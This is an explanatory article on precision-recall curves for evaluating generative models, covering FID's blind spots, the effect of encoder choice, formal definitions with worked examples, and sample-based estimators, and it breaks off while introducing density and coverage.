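# Precision and recall for generative models: what the metrics measure and how the choice of feature space changes the curves

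## Why one score is not enough, and why images are compared through an encoder

A generative model learns from real examples, most often images, and produces new ones. Precision and recall are two measures of its quality. Precision is the share of the model's output that resembles the real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the model can produce. In 2018, researchers borrowed both terms from the evaluation of classifiers, and they now use them alongside an older single-number score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). For images, all three measures normally rely on a separate neural network, the encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers before the comparison.

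### Two ways to fail

A generative model's outputs follow a probability distribution, Q, which should match P, the distribution of the real data. For many image models, nobody can compute the probability of a given image under Q. For example, a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random noise into images by competing with another network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. It produces samples but doesn't give their probabilities. P is also known only through a dataset. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (Morales, Jurie and Fadili, 2025) starts from the premise that any measured closeness between P and Q is really closeness between two finite sets of samples.

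A generative model can fail by producing things that do not belong, such as a face with one eye smeared into the cheek, or by leaving out things that do. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows samples from two GANs that should have learned all ten handwritten digits but produce only 1s. Researchers call the first failure a lack of fidelity and the second a lack of diversity. When the data fall into clusters, or modes, they also speak of inventing modes and dropping modes.

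Bad faces are easy to spot by eye, but nothing in a model's samples shows which kinds of face it never generates. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) therefore rates manual inspection as direct evidence of image quality but weak evidence of diversity.

Likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to held-out real data, is not enough either, even for models where it can be computed. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model can have a high likelihood and still produce poor samples. Replacing 99% of an excellent model's samples with white noise lowers the log-likelihood of an image by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (natural-logarithm units), while two competing models can differ by thousands of nats on 32-by-32 images. The noisy model therefore scores almost as well as the original. Conversely, a lookup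 table of training images gives convincing samples but a poor likelihood on new data.

### One number for opposite failures

FID avoids likelihoods and works from samples alone. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it almost in passing, as a yardstick for a new training method. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through a classifier called Inception-V3, took the numbers from its last pooling layer, and fitted a Gaussian to each of the two sets. FID is the squared Fréchet distance between the Gaussians:

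$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score is better. To test the score, Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces, or replaced some of the photographs with unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. This strength partly explains why the field adopted the score, but they did not test whether FID could distinguish one kind of damage from another.

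The score cannot distinguish a model that misses some of the data from one that produces wrong outputs, as an example with single numbers in place of images shows. Suppose half the real values are −1 and half are +1, and a model only outputs +1. Its outputs are all correct, but it misses half the data. The real data have mean 0 and variance 1, the model has mean 1 and variance 0, and the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2. Now suppose all the real values are +1, and the model outputs −1 half the time and +1 the other half. This model covers all the data, but half its outputs are wrong. The formula is symmetric in P and Q, so the score is again 2.

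This complaint led Sajjadi and colleagues to precision and recall. They found pairs of GANs that had similar FIDs but failed in different ways. In one pair, two models of handwritten digits both had an FID of 49, but one drew a subset of the digits well and the other drew all of them badly. The difference in quality also showed in a separate digit classifier's average confidence, which was 96.7% for the first model's images and 88.6% for the second's. They also ran a controlled test without a generator. The reference set held photographs from five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and the "generated" sets were other real photographs from a growing number of classes. A set with four classes (one missing) and a set with six (one too many) had similar FIDs.

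The same thing happens with stronger models. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) compared four setups of StyleGAN, a face generator. Two had nearly equal FID, but one produced good faces with limited variety, while nearly all the faces from the other were low quality. The setup with the best FID produced obviously flawed images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that FID weights variation heavily, and they doubt that any application would favour the setup with the low-quality faces.

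Despite these problems, FID is still the most widely used metric, according to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows two visibly different pentagon-shaped sets of points that have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is exactly 0. It also reports FID for real photographs, treated as if a model had made them. A random 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large labelled photograph collection, get an FID of 4.13 against the full training set of 1.2 million, and 50,000 images get 0.85. Either score would look very strong for a generative model. Because the photographs are real, the remaining distance mostly reflects sample size, and Borji also describes how small samples raise FID. More worryingly, a model that had merely memorised those 10,000 pictures would also score 4.13.

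Reporting precision and recall separately distinguishes opposite failures that a single score can confuse. However, the most common estimates of both are also perfect for the two pentagons. Two numbers may also be too few. Of the two digit models with an FID of 49, the one with clean digits has higher precision at recalls below about 0.6, and the other has higher precision above that. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore proposed a curve of precision-recall pairs.

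### Why pixels will not do

All of these measures need a way to judge how alike two samples are. Euclidean distance between pixel values can be misleading for images because it can be large even when two images look nearly the same. Theis and colleagues tested this on 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They cut a 28-by-28 window from each image, shifted the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked for the nearest neighbour of each shifted crop among the originals. The shifted crops looked almost unchanged, but in the printed examples a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different image the nearest neighbour. A precision score based on pixel distances could therefore rate a slightly shifted copy of a real image as less realistic than an unrelated image.

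The size of images is another problem. A face from FFHQ, the dataset used in many of the StyleGAN experiments, consists of about 3 million numbers. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) found in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that precision and recall are already hard to estimate on synthetic data with far fewer dimensions. They give this as one reason for moving to a smaller space. Their other reason is that distances in a well-chosen space can match human perception.

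An encoder is a fixed neural network, usually one already trained on another task, that converts an image into a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. These vectors lie in the feature space, where the distance between two vectors serves as a measure of how similar the images are. Researchers hope a network that can recognise a dog anywhere in the frame will give similar vectors to two photographs of dogs, even if the dogs are in different positions.

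The drawback is that two images that differ only in a detail the encoder discards map to the same point, and no later step can separate them. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which regions of an image matter most to the Fréchet distance under different encoders. With Inception-V3, those regions were typically outside the face in pictures of faces, and they centred on a single object in pictures of bedrooms. Inception-V3 was trained to classify objects, and the regions matched the object class it assigned to the picture.

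### The encoders in use

Five encoders come up again and again in this literature.

- Inception-V3 is the network behind FID. Its developers trained it to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and evaluators read off 2,048 numbers per image.
- VGG16 is another classifier trained on ImageNet, with an output of 4,096 numbers. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues built their version of precision and recall on it.
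- DINOv2 learned without labels, from 142 million images. In training, two encoders receive different views of the same image, and a predictor learns to map one output to the other. Sykes and colleagues use a small version with 384 outputs. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine encoders and checked them against human judgements of realism, recommend a larger one, which returns longer vectors.
- CLIP learned from captions. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and the two learn together to predict which text belongs to which image. Only the image half matters here. Its output size depends on the version.
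- VGG16 with random weights has learned nothing at all. The idea comes from the 2020 work that introduced density and coverage, two alternatives to precision and recall. Sykes and colleagues find it attractive because an untrained network carries no bias from any dataset. It also makes a useful control: if a random network and a trained one give the same curve, the training can hardly be what shaped it.

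A network's name does not fully specify an encoder, because the features can come from different layers. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried the intermediate layers of VGG16 and a layer close to its output. The later layer worked considerably better for their purposes. They suspect this is because it depends less on the exact position of things in the image.

### From two sets of images to a curve

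Put in order, an evaluation runs through five steps, and each involves a choice that can move the result.

1. Choose a reference set of real images and bring them to the right size. This sounds like housekeeping, but Stein and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for one StyleGAN variant whose developers had reported 4.30, and traced the whole difference to the filter used for shrinking the photographs. They also compared against a sample of 50,000 ImageNet images where most papers use all 1.3 million. That raised FID slightly for most models and left their order unchanged.
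2. Draw a generated set from the model. Sampling settings matter a great deal at this step. Stein and colleagues ran a single trained image generator at two strengths of guidance, a setting that makes outputs more typical of the requested class and less varied. FID went from 2.80 to 17.24, although the images at the stronger setting looked more realistic to people. The training run matters too, since Morales and colleagues get different curves from the same architecture after different random starts.
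3. Pass both sets through an encoder, which means settling on a network, a size and a layer.
4. Apply an estimator, a recipe that turns two clouds of vectors into values of precision and recall. Sajjadi and colleagues sort the vectors into 20 clusters and compare the counts. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues instead draw a ball around each vector, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and count how many vectors from the other set fall inside. A larger k raises both numbers. They use k = 3 with 50,000 images per set, while Stein and colleagues use k = 5 with 10,000, so a "precision" of 0.7 need not mean the same thing in the two papers.
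5. Report the curve, or boil it down. Most papers give only the highest precision and the highest recall. The area under the curve is a tempting summary, but Sykes and colleagues point out that a curve and its mirror image have the same area, which brings back the very fault that precision and recall were supposed to fix.

The encoder is the hardest of these choices to make. If the estimator is sound, using more images brings the estimate closer to a fixed value. There is no similar rule for choosing an encoder, because each one turns P and Q into a different pair of distributions with its own true curve. Two encoders can therefore give different curves even with unlimited data and a perfect estimator.

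Sykes and colleagues meet this problem when they compare generated pictures of butterflies with generated pictures of blue butterflies. Recall should drop because blue butterflies are only a subset of all butterflies, but the drop can appear only if the encoder keeps information about colour. They caution that their reading of the result also depends strongly on whether the encoder keeps pose and background. With ordinary models, we don't know in advance what the precision-recall curve should look like, so it is hard to tell which of its features come from the model and which from the encoder. A low recall might mean that the model lacks variety or that the encoder magnifies an unimportant difference, while a high recall might mean that the model has full coverage or that the encoder doesn't capture what is missing.

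## The precision-recall curve defined

Two numbers would be enough if a model's only faults were leaving things out and adding things that do not belong, but models also get proportions wrong. Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a model draws flawless cats 80% of the time and flawless dogs the other 20%. Drawing too many cats seems like a loss of precision, and drawing too few dogs seems like a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues chose a curve because they did not want to attribute the mismatch to either one.

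### The common part

The definition looks for something that the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q have in common. A pair (α, β) is achievable if there is a probability distribution μ such that, for every set of outcomes,

$$P \ge \beta\mu \quad \text{and} \quad Q \ge \alpha\mu .$$

Precision α is then the share of Q that μ accounts for, and recall β is the share of P that μ accounts for. Another way to write the same condition is as two mixtures:

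$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q .$$

Here ν_P is the part of the real data that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of the model's output that does not match the real data. The PR curve is the outer edge of the achievable pairs of precision and recall, where you cannot raise both at once.

In the cats and dogs example, taking μ = Q counts all of the model's output as common, so precision is 1. Recall is the largest β for which 0.5 ≥ 0.8β (cats) and 0.5 ≥ 0.2β (dogs), which is 0.625. Taking μ = P instead gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4, because dogs make up only 0.2 of the model's output but 0.5 of the data. Other choices of μ give the pairs in between, and all of these pairs describe the same, unchanged model.

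Sajjadi and colleagues worked with a finite list of possible outcomes. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, extended the definition to arbitrary distributions, including continuous ones. Several properties carry over:

- The pair (1, 1) is achievable only if P and Q are identical.
- If P and Q have no overlap, the curve shrinks to the point (0, 0).
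- If a pair is achievable, so is any pair with lower precision, lower recall or both.
- Exchanging P and Q exchanges precision and recall. The two opposite failures that get the same FID therefore get mirror-image curves.

The extension by Simon and colleagues had a small flaw. It allowed β to be 0, in which case μ = Q satisfies both conditions for any P, so even a model that produces only unrealistic samples would get a precision of 1 at a recall of 0. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) fixed this in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* by excluding any μ that puts mass where P or Q has none.

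### A formula for every point

Nobody could search through every possible μ, but there is no need to. Fix the ratio of precision to recall and call it λ, so that β = α/λ. The condition P ≥ βμ becomes λP ≥ αμ. Since Q ≥ αμ as well, αμ can never exceed the smaller of λP and Q. The total mass of μ is 1, so adding up over all outcomes shows that α is at most the total mass of min(λP, Q). That limit is achievable: take min(λP, Q) itself and rescale it to a total of 1 to get μ. The best pair with ratio λ is therefore

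$$\alpha_\lambda = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big), \qquad \beta_\lambda = \frac{\alpha_\lambda}{\lambda} .$$

For continuous distributions, an integral over densities replaces the sum. On a plot with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, λ is the slope of a line from the origin, and (α_λ, β_λ) is the point where that line leaves the achievable region. As λ increases, this point moves along the curve from the high-recall end to the high-precision end.

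At λ = 1, precision and recall are both equal to 1 minus the total variation distance between P and Q. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. The link extends to the rest of the curve. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so, as Sykes and colleagues write it,

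$$\alpha_\lambda = \frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \lVert \lambda P - Q \rVert_{TV} .$$

Estimating a point on the PR curve is therefore exactly as hard as estimating a total variation distance, which is hard in high dimensions.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and Q = (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5). To compute the table, we take the smaller of λP and Q for each outcome and add these values.

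| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Precision α | Recall β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | | |
| Minimum at λ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum at λ = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Minimum at λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Minimum at λ = 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.8 |

As λ rises above 0.8, precision stays at 0.5 and recall falls. As λ drops below 1/3, recall stays at 0.8 and precision falls. So the curve starts flat at a precision of 0.5, bends downwards once recall passes 0.625, and drops vertically at a recall of 0.8. The highest precision is 0.5 and the highest recall is 0.8, but no single μ achieves both.

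The point at λ = 0.5 satisfies the definition. The minimum there is (0.25, 0.1, 0, 0), and dividing it by its total of 0.35 gives μ = (5/7, 2/7, 0, 0). Then βμ is (0.5, 0.2, 0, 0), which does not exceed P in any cell, and αμ is (0.25, 0.1, 0, 0), which does not exceed Q in any cell. Subtracting βμ from P leaves 0.1 in cell 2 and 0.2 in cell 3, a total of 0.3, which is 1 minus the recall.

### Dropped, invented and re-weighted modes

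The example contains three faults, and each affects a different part of the curve. Cell 3 is a dropped mode. It holds 0.2 of the real data, but the model never produces it, so the curve stops 0.2 short of full recall. Cell 4 is an invented mode that holds half of the model's output and none of the data, so the curve stays 0.5 below full precision. Siry and colleagues read plots this way, using the horizontal gap to measure what the model drops and the vertical gap to measure what it invents.

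The curve bends because both distributions contain cells 1 and 2 but in different proportions (5 to 3 in the data and 4 to 1 in the output). If the model had kept the data's proportions in those two cells, the curve would have been a rectangle with its corner at a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, but the different proportions cut that corner off.

Each fault can also occur alone. Simon and colleagues describe a reference set of faces that is about 60% women and a second set that contains only women. This is pure dropping, and the true curve is a rectangle with precision 1 and recall 0.6. The cats and dogs example is pure re-weighting. Its curve reaches full precision and full recall, but never both at the same point.

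### The same curve from a classifier's mistakes

Simon and colleagues also found a second form of the definition, which Sykes and colleagues later used to build estimators of the whole curve and to reinterpret earlier metrics. Take a classifier that looks at a sample and labels it either "real" (from P) or "generated" (from Q). Following Sykes and colleagues, the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the classifier labels a real sample as generated, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it labels a generated sample as real. Then

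$$\alpha_\lambda = \min_f \big\{ \lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}(f) + \mathrm{FNR}(f) \big\},$$

where the minimum runs over all possible classifiers f.

Labelling an outcome as generated adds λP to the total, the weighted mass of the real samples that are then mislabelled. Labelling it as real adds Q. The best classifier assigns whichever label adds less, so each outcome contributes min(λP, Q), and these contributions sum to α_λ. In the worked example at λ = 0.5, the best classifier labels cells 1 and 4 as generated and cells 2 and 3 as real. Its false positive rate is 0.5 and its false negative rate is 0.1, so the total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35, as before.

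High precision and recall for a model therefore mean that even the best classifier makes many mistakes. A worse classifier makes more mistakes, so it gives values that are too high. In the example, labelling everything as generated gives 0.5, and labelling everything as real gives 1. This overestimation matters when estimating from samples, because the best classifier is then unknown.

Siry and colleagues point out that this curve is different from the classifier's own PR curve. In information retrieval, precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are flagged. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the classifier just described would have a precision of 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, at spotting generated samples, and a recall of 0.9. At the same λ, the generative model has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.7. A bad generator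 tends to lower the generative model's curve and raise the classifier's, because its samples are easy to detect. The generative model's curve is more closely related to the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Siry and colleagues proved that one can calculate the generative model's PR curve from the ROC curve of the best classifiers, and vice versa.

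The classifier form also reveals a problem with raw images. The definition doesn't measure distance, so a generated picture that differs from every real one only by a faint pattern of noise counts as no match. Simon and colleagues argue that even the best generators of the time left some such artefact. A perfect pixel classifier would then never make a mistake, and the true curve would be the single point (0, 0), however good the pictures looked. For this reason, they call the move to a feature space a necessary evil. Everything above then applies to the distributions of feature vectors.

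### Why the two ends of the curve mislead

Improved precision and recall, the 2019 metrics from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, established the practice of estimating only the two ends of the curve, the highest precision and the highest recall. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) still defines precision as the share of Q that falls inside the support of P (roughly, the region where P has any mass) and recall as the share of P that falls inside the support of Q.

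"Any mass at all" is a very weak requirement. As λ grows without limit, min(λP, Q) becomes Q wherever P is above zero, so an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion under P counts as fully covered. *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates two plainly different distributions that would get essentially perfect precision and recall under this approach.

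If P and Q are Gaussians of the same width, the highest precision and the highest recall are both exactly 1, however far apart the centres are, because each distribution has some mass everywhere. The middle of the curve is much more informative. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.62 when the centres are one standard deviation apart, 0.13 at three and 0.003 at six. With the centres six standard deviations apart, precision can still approach 1, but recall has fallen to about one in fifty million by the time precision reaches one half.

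Several papers tested their metrics by moving one Gaussian away from another, and took the fall in their scores as a success. In *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) point out that the quantity these papers meant to estimate stays at 1 throughout. They argue that two faults compensated for each other, because the quantity was a poor target and the estimators failed to estimate it accurately.

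Mixtures have the same problem. Sykes and colleagues built an example in 64 dimensions with four Gaussian modes, weighted 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 in P and 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in Q. The true curve reaches 1 at both ends because of the Gaussians' tails, but a plot of it shows plateaus at a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, the maximums that the weights suggest. Precision exceeds 0.8 only at recalls below 10⁻⁵⁰, so no plot could show the rise and no set of samples could detect it.

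### Support and co-support

The usual formula for the highest precision, the share of Q inside the support of P, is also ambiguous because P has many supports. A support of P is any set that contains all of P's mass, so adding or removing a set of points with zero probability under P gives another support, which can contain a very different share of Q.

Suppose P is white noise, with each pixel an independent Gaussian random number, and Q always returns the same photograph of a dog. The set of all images is a support of P and contains the photograph, so precision is 1. The set of all images except that photograph is an equally valid support of P, because white noise has zero probability of producing that exact image. If we use this set instead, precision is 0.

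Sykes and colleagues replace the support with a "co-support". This is a set A with two properties:

- P and Q have no overlap outside A.
- Any part of A that has zero mass under one distribution also has zero mass under the other.

The highest precision is the share of Q inside A, and it is the same whichever co-support one picks as A. P and Q do not overlap on the part of one co-support that lies outside another, so that part splits into a piece with no mass under P and a piece with no mass under Q. By the second property, neither piece has any mass under either distribution. For white noise and the dog photograph, the empty set is a co-support, so the highest precision is 0, which is the sensible answer.

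The repair is correct but doesn't help much. If the model adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the dog photograph, P and Q both have some mass everywhere, so the co-support is the whole space. The highest precision then returns to 1, even though every output is still recognisably a dog and the data are still static. Sykes and colleagues conclude that the extreme values are the wrong thing to estimate, with or without the correction. They also raise the practical objection that these values depend on the tails of the distributions, which samples hardly ever reach.

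I think the case against defining precision and recall as the curve's extreme values is nearly unanswerable. Published scores can still be useful, because the estimators behind them do not return 1 for distant Gaussians. But that usefulness comes mostly from the estimator, not from the quantity it is supposed to approximate.

### Summaries of the whole curve

A table of many models has no room for curves, so people want a pair of numbers that summarizes each curve better than its two endpoints do. Sykes and colleagues compare four ways to get such a pair.

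- **Area under the curve.** This uses every point, but it is a single number with the mirror-image problem noted earlier.
- **F-scores.** Sajjadi and colleagues proposed F_8 and F_1/8. Each is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, taken at whichever point of the curve makes it largest. F_8 gives recall 64 times the weight of precision, and F_1/8 does the reverse.
- **The median point.** Draw the line from the origin that cuts the area under the curve in half, and report the precision and recall where it meets the curve.
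- **Precision at 5% recall**, paired with recall at 5% precision. This stops just short of the two ends, before the tails take over.

The F-scores need a warning. Sykes and colleagues write the formula with precision and recall exchanged, so their F_8 is the score that leans towards precision. The formula for the original version is

$$F_b = \max_\lambda \frac{(1+b^2)\,\alpha_\lambda\beta_\lambda}{b^2\alpha_\lambda + \beta_\lambda} .$$

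The next table gives all four summaries for three pairs of distributions from above, using the original F-scores. Where a summary has two values, the one for precision comes first.

| | Four cells | Cats and dogs | Gaussians three standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest precision, highest recall | 0.50, 0.80 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| F_1/8, F_8 | 0.50, 0.78 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.34, 0.34 |
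| Median point | 0.42, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.68 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Precision at 5% recall, recall at 5% precision | 0.50, 0.80 | 1, 1 | 0.29, 0.29 |

All four measures handle the Gaussians far better than the extreme values do. In the harder test with cats and dogs, the wrong proportions don't change precision at 5% recall and barely change the F-scores. Each F-score depends on one point near an end of the curve, so the middle can change without affecting it. Only the area and the median point change clearly.

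The median point agrees with the extreme values when a model only drops modes or only invents them. When proportions are also wrong, the median point combines the errors in proportions with the dropped or invented modes. The median precision for the four cells is 0.42, lower than 0.5 because of the re-weighting, and a reader who saw only the 0.42 could not tell that half of the output was invented. The F-scores are better for detecting dropped or invented modes, and the median point is better when proportions matter too.

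### Related curves and divergences

The PR curve belongs to a family that Djolonga and colleagues call divergence frontiers. These are also defined using a distribution μ that is close to both P and Q, but closeness is measured with a Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that has an adjustable order. At infinite order, the divergence of μ from Q is the logarithm of the largest ratio μ/Q. The condition Q ≥ αμ holds exactly when α is no larger than the smallest ratio Q/μ, so the best α for a given μ is e raised to the negative of that divergence. The same relationship holds for β and P. The infinite-order frontier is therefore the PR curve on a logarithmic scale. Djolonga and colleagues proved this for discrete distributions, and Siry and colleagues for general ones. At order zero, the divergence between P and Q themselves depends only on their supports and gives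 the curve's extreme values.

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a frontier of this kind mainly to evaluate generated text. It compares P and Q with mixtures of the two and summarises the frontier by an area, an integral along it, or its midpoint. In the text experiments, the summaries based on this type of divergence correlated perfectly with each other, so the choice of summary made little difference there.

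Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* that maximising α_λ for a fixed λ amounts to minimising a particular divergence between P and Q. They also showed that more familiar divergences are weighted sums of these along the curve. The weights are 1/λ² for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which likelihood training minimises, and 1/λ for its reverse. The Kullback-Leibler divergence therefore puts relatively more weight on small λ, the recall end, which helps to explain why models trained by likelihood tend to cover the data but produce lower-quality samples.

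Verine and colleagues then trained an image generator, BigGAN, on CIFAR-10 with different values of λ and scored the results with improved precision and recall. With λ = 0.1, precision was 82% and recall 75%. With λ = 20, precision rose to 90% and recall fell to 22%. Ordinary training gave 87% precision and 66% recall. In practice λ is a rough control, since precision did not rise steadily between λ = 0.1 and λ = 20 and was only 83% at λ = 5.

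## Estimating the curve from samples

The formulas so far require P and Q to be known, but an evaluator has only two finite sets of feature vectors. A real vector and a generated one almost never coincide, so if we treated the two sets as the distributions, they would have no overlap and the curve would be the single point (0, 0). Every estimator therefore needs a rule for when a generated sample is close enough to the real data to count as a match.

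A toy dataset helps to compare the rules. It has five real samples and five generated ones, each with a single feature:

- Real: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14.
- Generated: 0.5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

Four of the five real samples sit close together, and the fifth, at 14, is an outlier. One generated sample lies among the real ones, and the other four lie in a gap with no real data, so a sensible precision is about 0.2. Recall is less clear, because the generated sample at 0.5 could count as covering the whole group of four (a recall of 0.8) or only the two real samples closest to it (0.4).

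### Clusters and histograms

Sajjadi and colleagues pool the real and generated features and sort them with mini-batch k-means, a fast algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. They use 20 clusters. The share of real samples in each cluster c gives a histogram P̂, and the share of generated samples gives a histogram Q̂. The formula for discrete distributions then applies directly:

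$$\hat\alpha_\lambda = \sum_c \min\big(\lambda \hat P(c),\, \hat Q(c)\big) .$$

"Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall" evaluates the curve at m slopes, λ = tan(iπ/(2(m+1))) for i from 1 to m, which spaces the lines from the origin at equal angles. K-means starts from random centres and can produce different clusters each time, so the paper repeats the whole procedure several times and averages the curves.

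On the toy data, the best division into three clusters puts 0.5 with the four close real samples, 7 to 10 in a second cluster and 14 in a third. The histograms are (0.8, 0, 0.2) for the real data and (0.2, 0.8, 0) for the generated data. They give a good estimate of the curve, a rectangle with a highest precision of 0.2 and a highest recall of 0.8. With two clusters, 14 joins the samples from 7 to 10, the histograms become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the highest precision and recall both rise to 1. With ten clusters, every sample has its own cluster and the curve shrinks to the point (0, 0).

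The number of clusters matters for photographs as well. Simon and colleagues compared sets that each held 80 ImageNet classes. With only 20 clusters, different classes had to share a cluster, so the curves showed much more overlap than the sets really had. Adding clusters doesn't always fix the curve. They also compared the reference set of faces that is 60% women with the second set of only women, and every number of clusters they tried smoothed away the sharp corner at a recall of 0.6.

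Kynkäänniemi and colleagues raised a different objection about truncation, which keeps a generator's random inputs close to their average so that the images become cleaner and more alike. They suspect that truncation packs many generated images into a small region of the feature space, where these images form clusters that contain no real ones. Precision is then low even though the images are good. Using fewer clusters reduces this problem but inflates recall.

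### A trained classifier

Simon and colleagues replaced the clusters with the classifier form of the definition. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Pair each real sample with a generated one. A coin toss sends one of the two to a training set and the other to a test set.
2. Train a classifier on the training set to give high scores to real samples. They took the median of ten linear classifiers, each trained separately on Inception features.
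3. For every possible threshold on the score, measure the false positive rate and the false negative rate on the test set.
4. For each λ, report the smallest value of λ FPR + FNR over all thresholds.

Apart from sampling noise, this method can only overestimate the curve, because the trained classifier can't beat the best possible one. The size of the overestimate depends on how flexible the classifier is. A linear classifier on a single feature is just one cut-off. The toy data has only ten points, too few to split, so we use all of them. At λ = 1, the best cut-off lies between 3 and 7. It mislabels the points at 14 and 0.5, so precision and recall are both 0.4. A classifier that could also label everything above 12 as real would mislabel only one point, and precision and recall would both be 0.2.

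Clustering also acts as a crude classifier, since a histogram corresponds to a classifier that must give every sample in a cluster the same label. Each term min(λP̂(c), Q̂(c)) is the smaller of the two weighted errors that labeling the whole cluster can produce. But k-means places its clusters using the same samples that it then counts, and Simon and colleagues point out that the result is not guaranteed to be an overestimate.

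Sajjadi and colleagues had already argued against training a classifier, partly because every new generative model needs a new one, which is seldom practical. Splitting the data into training and test sets also leaves fewer samples for each. In the experiment with generated faces, Simon and colleagues had 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and kept 100 of each for testing, so the measured error rates could only change in steps of 0.01.

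### Balls around samples

Improved precision and recall dropped both the curve and the training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argued that the two ends of the curve are enough to separate quality from coverage, and estimated them directly. Write x₁, …, x_N for the real features and y₁, …, y_M for the generated ones. Let B_k(x) be the ball around x that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The union of the balls around the real samples serves as an estimate of the support of P, and the union of the balls around the generated samples as an estimate of the support of Q. Then

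$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf 1\Big[y_j \in \bigcup_i B_k(x_i)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B_k(y_j)\Big],$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated samples inside at least one real ball, and recall is the share of real samples inside at least one generated ball.

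The method builds the two supports separately, so a dense clump of generated images can't form its own cluster and lower precision. The balls are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe the choice of k as a compromise between covering the whole support and not overestimating its volume. They chose k = 3 because it mostly kept the scores from getting stuck at 0 or 1 in tests on various datasets and GANs. They used 50,000 samples per set because that was already standard for FID.

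The adaptive radius is also the main weakness. With k = 2 on the toy data, the balls around the real samples 0, 1, 2 and 3 have radii of 2, 1, 1 and 2. The second-nearest neighbour of the outlier at 14 is 2, so its ball has a radius of 12 and stretches from 2 to 26, which covers all four generated samples in the gap. The outlier therefore raises precision from 0.2 to 1.

Recall has the mirror-image problem. The generated sample at 0.5 is far from the others, so its ball has a radius of 7.5 and contains four of the five real samples, for a recall of 0.8, which seems reasonable. If we move that sample to −5, the model no longer produces anything near the main group of real samples, but recall stays at 0.8 because the ball around −5 has a radius of 13 and still contains all four of them.

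### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, set out to fix these problems. Their first change was to count how many real balls contain each generated sample, where improved precision only checks whether any ball does:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[y_j \in B_k(x_i)\big] .$$

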